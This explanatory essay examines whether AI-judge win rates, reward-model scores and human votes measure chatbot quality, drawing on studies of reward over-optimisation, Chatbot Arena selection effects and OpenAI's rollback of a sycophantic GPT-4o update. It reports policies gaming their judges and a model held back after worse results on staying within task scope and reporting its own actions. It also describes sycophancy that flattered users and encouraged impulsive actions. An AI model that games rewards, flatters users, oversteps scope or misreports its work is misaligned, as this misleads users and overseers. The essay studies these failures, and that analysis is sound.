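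This team, from Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings, then used those judges to train chat models with reinforcement learning. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Models trained against the immediate judges showed ordinary over-optimisation, as their scores from the training judge rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges kept improving on both scores, which would normally be good evidence of real progress.

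The high scores came from answers that fooled the judges instead of doing what the prompt asked. The same tricks also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-v2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, a tuned Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. A second judge is therefore a useful check on a win rate only if it doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses.

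This was hard to predict from testing the judges on fixed answers. After training, the immediate and reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b's ratings to a fairly similar degree, yet they produced very different chat models. Agreement figures only show how well a judge rates ordinary answers, and a model trained to win can learn to write very unusual ones.

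## Reward-model scores tested as a measure of quality

An explicit reward model is usually cheaper to run than a large AI judge, but developers also use reward models to train policies and label preference pairs. A language model tuned with the help of a reward model will usually score higher on that reward model, whether or not its answers have improved.

### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem without human raters. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a "gold" standard, so an answer counted as good if this model scored it highly. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers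 with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. The curves were so regular that a formula based on best-of-n results up to $n = 1{,}000$ correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the PPO formula to DPO win rates.

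Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy didn't make over-optimisation worse. It started with a higher gold score and improved less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

Comparisons of training methods by reward at a given KL divergence can depend on which reward is measured. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the proxy score at a given KL divergence went up, but the gold score did not measurably change. A plot of the proxy score alone would have shown an improvement that did not appear in the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

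### Why the score can rise faster than quality

Suppose that a proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

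where $a$ is the proxy's accuracy on random pairs of answers. A proxy with 90% accuracy delivers about 0.90 points of real improvement per point of score. At 75% accuracy it delivers 0.50, and at 65% only 0.21. Many reward models have accuracies in that lower range on human preferences, so even in this mild case much of a score gain could be noise.

But noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when added length no longer improves the answers.

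A synthetic gold standard lets researchers measure "true" quality throughout training and isolate the errors a proxy makes when learning from labels, but it can't reveal errors in the labels. People sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a policy can exploit that too. The gold and proxy models may also share weaknesses, since both were versions of GPT-3, and a policy that exploits a shared weakness raises both scores. The curves therefore probably understate how much over-optimisation people would notice.

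The gold models in later experiments have the same limits. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested one popular choice, ArmoRM, on pairs of answers that a program could check, and ArmoRM picked the correct answer in only 61% of them. An experiment that uses ArmoRM as its gold standard can show how proxies depart from ArmoRM, but a high ArmoRM score does not guarantee that an answer is right.

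### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on fixed preference pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy will be. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 combinations.

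For each combination they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two are policies, one optimised against the proxy and one against the gold model. If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 2, the result is 0.5.

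The rank correlation between this figure and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for correlations of this size, but proxies with similar accuracy did often produce quite different policies. Released reward models differ in many ways, but these ten differed only in how many labels were wrong, which is probably the easiest difference for an accuracy test to detect.

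The correlation depended on which pairs the accuracy test used. For PPO, it was highest when the pairs had one very good answer and one middling one. For best-of-n sampling, pairs with a middling answer and a poor one gave a higher correlation. This would make sense if PPO pushes the policy further, so that the reward model must distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation from 0.64 to at most 0.69.

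Accuracy on a particular subject was a less reliable guide. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n sampling results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of answers the policy is likely to generate. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy barely changes.

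Take three answers whose true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a policy that writes each of them a third of the time. Two invented reward models score them like this:

| | Worst answer | Middling answer | Best answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 |

Both models score from 0 to 1, but A uses the rest of its scale for answers that the policy almost never writes. Without a KL penalty, the first small training step with B raises the average true reward 25 times as much as the first step with A. With enough training, though, A leads the policy to the best answer and B leads it to the middling one.

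Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B against six reward models, with ArmoRM as the gold standard. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. The sixth ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were compressed to be closer together. The table shows how properties of the reward models correlated with improvement after one pass over the training prompts.

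| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own score | Correlation with gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the policy's answers | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and both accuracies combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with very low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. The other five models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so they can't show which property matters more.

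Accuracy on other models' answers can mislead. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers (76%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). The one trained only on the policy's answers scored 63% on UltraFeedback answers and 66% on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

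Differences in training data may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Wen and colleagues, who found no consistent advantage in testing on the tuned model's own answers. Their ten reward models were all trained on the same pairs, apart from the flipped labels, so a model that was accurate on one kind of answer was probably accurate on others. The reward models in the Pythia experiment were trained on different kinds of answers, so a model that was accurate on one kind could be less accurate on another.

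High reward variance mainly makes training faster. In a second experiment with released reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. It didn't produce the largest increase in gold score because it was inaccurate, so comparing the training runs by their own reward scores would have led to choosing the wrong one.

Low variance also matters less when a reward model is used only to compare finished models, because researchers can still measure small differences in average score by scoring enough answers. The reward model's accuracy on those answers matters more.

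### Benchmarks checked against results

Researchers building newer benchmarks for reward models try to show that the scores predict something useful. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six sections, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

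Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The results were different for PPO, which Malik and colleagues tested by using 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table shows six of these reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their figures are comparable only within a column.

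| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the best benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but training against it hardly improved the policy. Another that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.6 points. Among reward models related to the policy and trained on similar prompts, all those with benchmark scores of about 50 or higher gave much the same result.

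Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same family as the policy. The variance argument might explain this, since a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly, but they didn't test that explanation. They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which is a sensible way to find out what a reward model can achieve but hides any decline later in training.

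Frick and colleagues evaluated tuned models by human votes instead of test scores. Nine popular reward models each ranked the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used each model's rankings to build preference pairs, trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO, and put the nine tuned models on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, the best had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untuned model. That difference corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against the untuned model.

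Four of the nine tuned models had ratings of 1172 to 1176, so tuning had not helped them. The model tuned with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models, had the lowest rating. Reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings. The best predictor of those ratings was a reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences, especially in its weaker categories. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chat models predicted almost nothing. These correlations are rough because there were only nine reward models, but the results show that a respected reward model can label a whole training set without making the policy more popular.

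The choice of statistic can also make a benchmark look better validated than it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports an NDCG of 0.93 between its ranking of reward models and their results in PPO. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The ordinary rank correlation for the same comparison was 0.37. The published correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, 0.37 could easily be due to chance. Two older benchmarks did worse on both statistics, so Personalized RewardBench may still be the best of the three.

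### When the reward model and the labels disagree

A tuned model can also get a low reward-model score because it was trained on labels that conflict with the reward model's rankings. *When Data is the Algorithm* measured how often this conflict occurs by running an independent reward model, FsfairX, over five open DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the fifth, which has only programming tasks, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see.

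The paper treats the remaining pairs as likely labelling errors. Some surely are, but reward models also make mistakes, so the disagreement rate can't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. With this much disagreement, a policy could learn UltraFeedback's labels perfectly and still be wrong by FsfairX's scores on a fifth or more of the pairs.

A better test is whether removing the disputed pairs improves training. The researchers combined the five datasets and kept only pairs in which the prompt was good, the chosen response scored reasonably high, and FsfairX's ranking matched the label. The table compares the average over 14 benchmarks after DPO on the filtered data with the average after DPO on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

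| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Filtered by quality and reward | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Same, with extra pairs for selected tasks | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Filtering alone helped only slightly, and it lowered scores on instruction following and code. The filter had removed many information-seeking and reasoning prompts that the model needed. Most of the improvement came after the researchers restored some of these, added more mathematics and code, and relaxed the quality rule for some prompts. So the reward model's scores contain useful information about the pairs, but selecting by score also changes which tasks a model learns, and that can matter more.

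### Fixing one bias can create another

Developers often try to make reward-model scores more trustworthy by removing a known bias, usually the preference for long answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, trained the final version of its open model against a Skywork reward model with a penalty proportional to answer length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how such a correction can go wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against another Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. With $\lambda$ at 8, cutting an answer by 34 tokens reduces the penalty by about 2.7 points. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest penalty, averaged over four seeds.

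| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on the open questions in TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

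The proposed mechanism is a link between length bias and confidence bias. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a policy can already score higher by omitting phrases that express doubt. Those phrases also take up tokens, so a length penalty adds to the benefit of omitting them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy exploits the length bias less and the confidence bias more.

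The experiment gives better evidence that confidence rose than it does for why accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to recall facts before committing to an answer, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. Links between biases also don't reliably predict how penalizing one bias will affect another. Across eight other models, answers that sided with a user who was in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, yet the length penalty did not significantly change results on a test of this behavior.

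Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always detect the problem, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. In their proof, the corrected reward model and the test set stay the same, but the correction succeeds for one reference model and does harm for another. Intuitively, a bias towards confidence has little effect on a model that seldom expresses doubt, but can ruin one that expresses doubt often and for good reason. Testers can tell whether the correction succeeded by measuring the tuned policy's own answers, including features that the correction didn't target. That result also assumes they know the true reward, which developers can only approximate with tests such as TriviaQA.

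They found an example in a published method that removes length bias from scores after training. On AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. None of the 30 published corrections that the team reviewed came with enough measurements to show that it had removed one bias without shifting the policy towards another.

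### Whose reward model gives the score

In these experiments, how much a score reveals about quality depends heavily on where the reward model comes from. A higher score from the reward model used to train the policy shows that the optimisation worked, but it is little evidence of quality, because the proxy scores in the gold-reward experiment rose whether answers were getting better or worse. The same circularity arises less visibly in DPO when one reward model both chooses the preference pairs and scores the resulting policy.

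A score from a reward model that had no part in training is evidence of quality, since the policy had no direct opportunity to learn that model's mistakes. Following this principle, *EnGRICH* (2026) trained the same starting policy against four different reward models, with the same prompts and settings, and compared the results using evaluators independent of all four.

Whether a reward model gives an independent measure of quality depends on which policy it scores. Khorasani and colleagues compared DPO with SimPO using Skywork-Reward-V2, which was independent of the policies they tested. *Rufus-Air* was trained against a version of the same reward model, so using Skywork-Reward-V2 to evaluate it would be circular.

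A reward model that wasn't used in training can still share biases with the one that was, because developers build many reward models from the same few base models and preference datasets. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the others did. This bias matters most when comparing models from different families, and it should largely cancel between two tuned versions of the same model. A shared bias toward longer or more confident answers would not cancel, because tuning can change both length and confidence.

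A second outside reward model helps most if it has a different base model and different training data. Disagreement between the two, as in *ECHO*, is a clear sign that neither score should be read as a direct measure of quality. Agreement is harder to interpret because both models may give higher scores to confident answers. Two such models might both have scored the shortened answers in the length-penalty experiment highly, although trivia questions with known answers showed that accuracy had fallen.

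## Human ratings and deployed systems

AI judges and reward models substitute for human raters, so the natural way to check them is to ask people. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies with popular chatbots also collect ratings from their own users. These human ratings come closer to what developers care about than any automatic score, but they become less reliable once developers use them to train a model or choose which version to release.

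### A gain that voters confirmed

Meng and colleagues relied only on automatic scores while developing their best SimPO model. They started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, and used the reward model ArmoRM to choose preference pairs from Gemma's own answers. Tuning raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 59.1%. The team then entered the tuned model in Chatbot Arena to see whether users agreed. In September 2024 it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma ranked 36th overall.

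This is good evidence of a real improvement, because the voters played no part in training or selecting the model. It is weaker evidence of how much the model improved. On AlpacaEval 2, the tuned Gemma scored far above GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5%), two leading commercial models of the time, but voters ranked it only 25th. The votes also don't show whether people prefer SimPO to DPO, because the team entered only the SimPO version. A DPO version of the same Gemma scored almost as high on Arena-Hard (58.9%).

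Developers also cannot take such agreement for granted, because voters liked four of Frick and colleagues' nine DPO models no better than the untuned model.

People outside the team also found a problem that the win rates had missed. After Meng and colleagues released SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, users told them that the models did worse on tests of specific skills. The team then retrained the model at several learning rates:

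| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemma after SimPO | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Llama after SimPO, half the learning rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama after SimPO, released version | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The released Llama more than doubled its win rate but lost 21 points in mathematics. Halving the learning rate would have kept most of the gain in win rate with almost no loss in either skill. Gemma lost almost nothing at any learning rate the team tried, so developers can't assume that settings that are safe for one model are safe for another.

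### An entry made for the voters

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating, but the rating was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. The experimental version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena added it a few days later.

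LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta hadn't mentioned that the results didn't apply to the freely available model.

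Chatbot Arena's adjustment for length and formatting lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth, a small drop compared with the gap between the two versions. Voters may also have liked things the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a friendly tone, or the versions may have differed in substance. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models have nearly equal ratings.

Votes also can't reflect weaknesses that voters have no chance to see. Chatbot Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most long documents. The Decoder reports that on a test of understanding long stories, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%.

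### Choosing among private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million contests and counted 27 private Meta entries in the run-up to Llama 4. Developers could test versions under false names, and the site published a score only for a model they released. A company could therefore enter many versions and release the one that scored best.

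Arena, formerly LMArena, disputes how much this helps. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on it. Separating two kinds of gain resolves much of the disagreement.

The first is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It is, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Those intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If every version is equally good, the highest rating will on average exceed the true one by the following amounts:

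| Identical versions tested | Expected gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of votes, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can be worth several places. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The two sets of figures are compatible because more votes make each rating more precise. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but they report about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the versions vary, which the researchers had to assume.

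The second kind of gain comes from real differences between versions, so new votes won't remove it. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both looked good enough to release in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can use votes to find their best model, which is reasonable if "best" means most popular with these voters. Willison objects that Arena's reply doesn't address developers' incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep the lower scores private. Arena has since said it will mark a model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes, if its developer tested more than ten versions at once.

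The voters' prompts also matter. In one set of 33,000 prompts, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month, so a developer with one month's prompts can partly prepare for the next. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that Arena-Hard involves no human votes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training for a benchmark's prompts than about winning human votes.

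Even without any selection, a model's rating depends on when people voted. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's rating reflected only the earlier prompts.

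### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside a chatbot come from people using it for their own purposes, so they avoid some of the oddities of a public contest. OpenAI had such ratings for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, when it released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

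OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. Results mostly looked good in offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and in a trial with a small share of users, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial seemed to like it.

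The update had also added thumbs ratings to the reward signals used in training. The trial therefore judged the model partly by a measure it had been trained to improve, which is circular in the same way as scoring a policy with its own reward model. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

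We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the trial, the offline tests or the sycophancy. User feedback had some use after the launch, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem.

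OpenAI concludes that it should have paid more attention to its testers. The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts are justified. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say whether testers had similar doubts about the others. Companies have more reason to explain a launch that went wrong than one that went well, so the few public cases can't show how often approval and quality diverge.

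### Approval, reflection and conduct

People use "alignment" for at least three targets: what a user prefers at first, what the user prefers in hindsight, and what the developer's rules require. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan that underestimates the costs. The user may at first prefer an answer that praises the plan, but after losing money wish the chatbot had pointed out the mistake. The developer may also have a written rule against flattery, which applies whatever the user prefers.

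The last two targets can also conflict. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous may still want that help a month later, while a safety rule requires the chatbot to refuse.

Thumbs ratings, Chatbot Arena votes and most preference datasets directly measure **what raters immediately prefer**. Win rates from AI judges and reward-model scores are mostly meant to predict those preferences, and the judges' agreement with people shows that they often do. But raters can't penalise an error they don't notice. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, examined 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

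That percentage is weak evidence. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. Random votes would also disagree with about half of any set of two-way verdicts, but they would be unlikely to rank strong models above weak ones, as the leaderboard usually does. The company may have picked close comparisons or applied a very different standard. A better test would repeat Feuer and colleagues' wrong-fact experiment with human raters, to show how often people miss such errors and whether confident wording makes them miss more.

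Measuring **what users would endorse on reflection** requires asking them again after they have checked an answer or acted on it. OpenAI said after the April episode that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is closer to what users would endorse, though repeated use alone wouldn't measure it, since people can keep returning to something they regret.

The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Approval was lower when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted.

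This result is consistent with people approving at first and changing their minds later, but the study didn't follow anyone over time. The researchers identified the second group partly by regret, so lower approval in that group is expected. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A developer could test the idea by randomly assigning users to two models, collecting ratings immediately, and asking the same people again some weeks later.

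**Specified conduct** means following a stated rule, such as refusing dangerous requests, telling the truth or staying within a task. Testers can measure it without asking whether anyone liked the answer, by counting refusals, comparing answers with known facts or checking which actions an agent took. By counting refusals, Razin and colleagues found that training two models on data that marked refusals as the preferred answers had made them refuse less often.

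These tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to include. Before the April update, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests, to hold back launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even if user trials look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. Expert testers are still useful because they can notice behaviour that no one has written a rule about.

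OpenAI's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. In September 2026 the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of conduct. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), one tested whether the model stayed within the authorised scope of a task, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.
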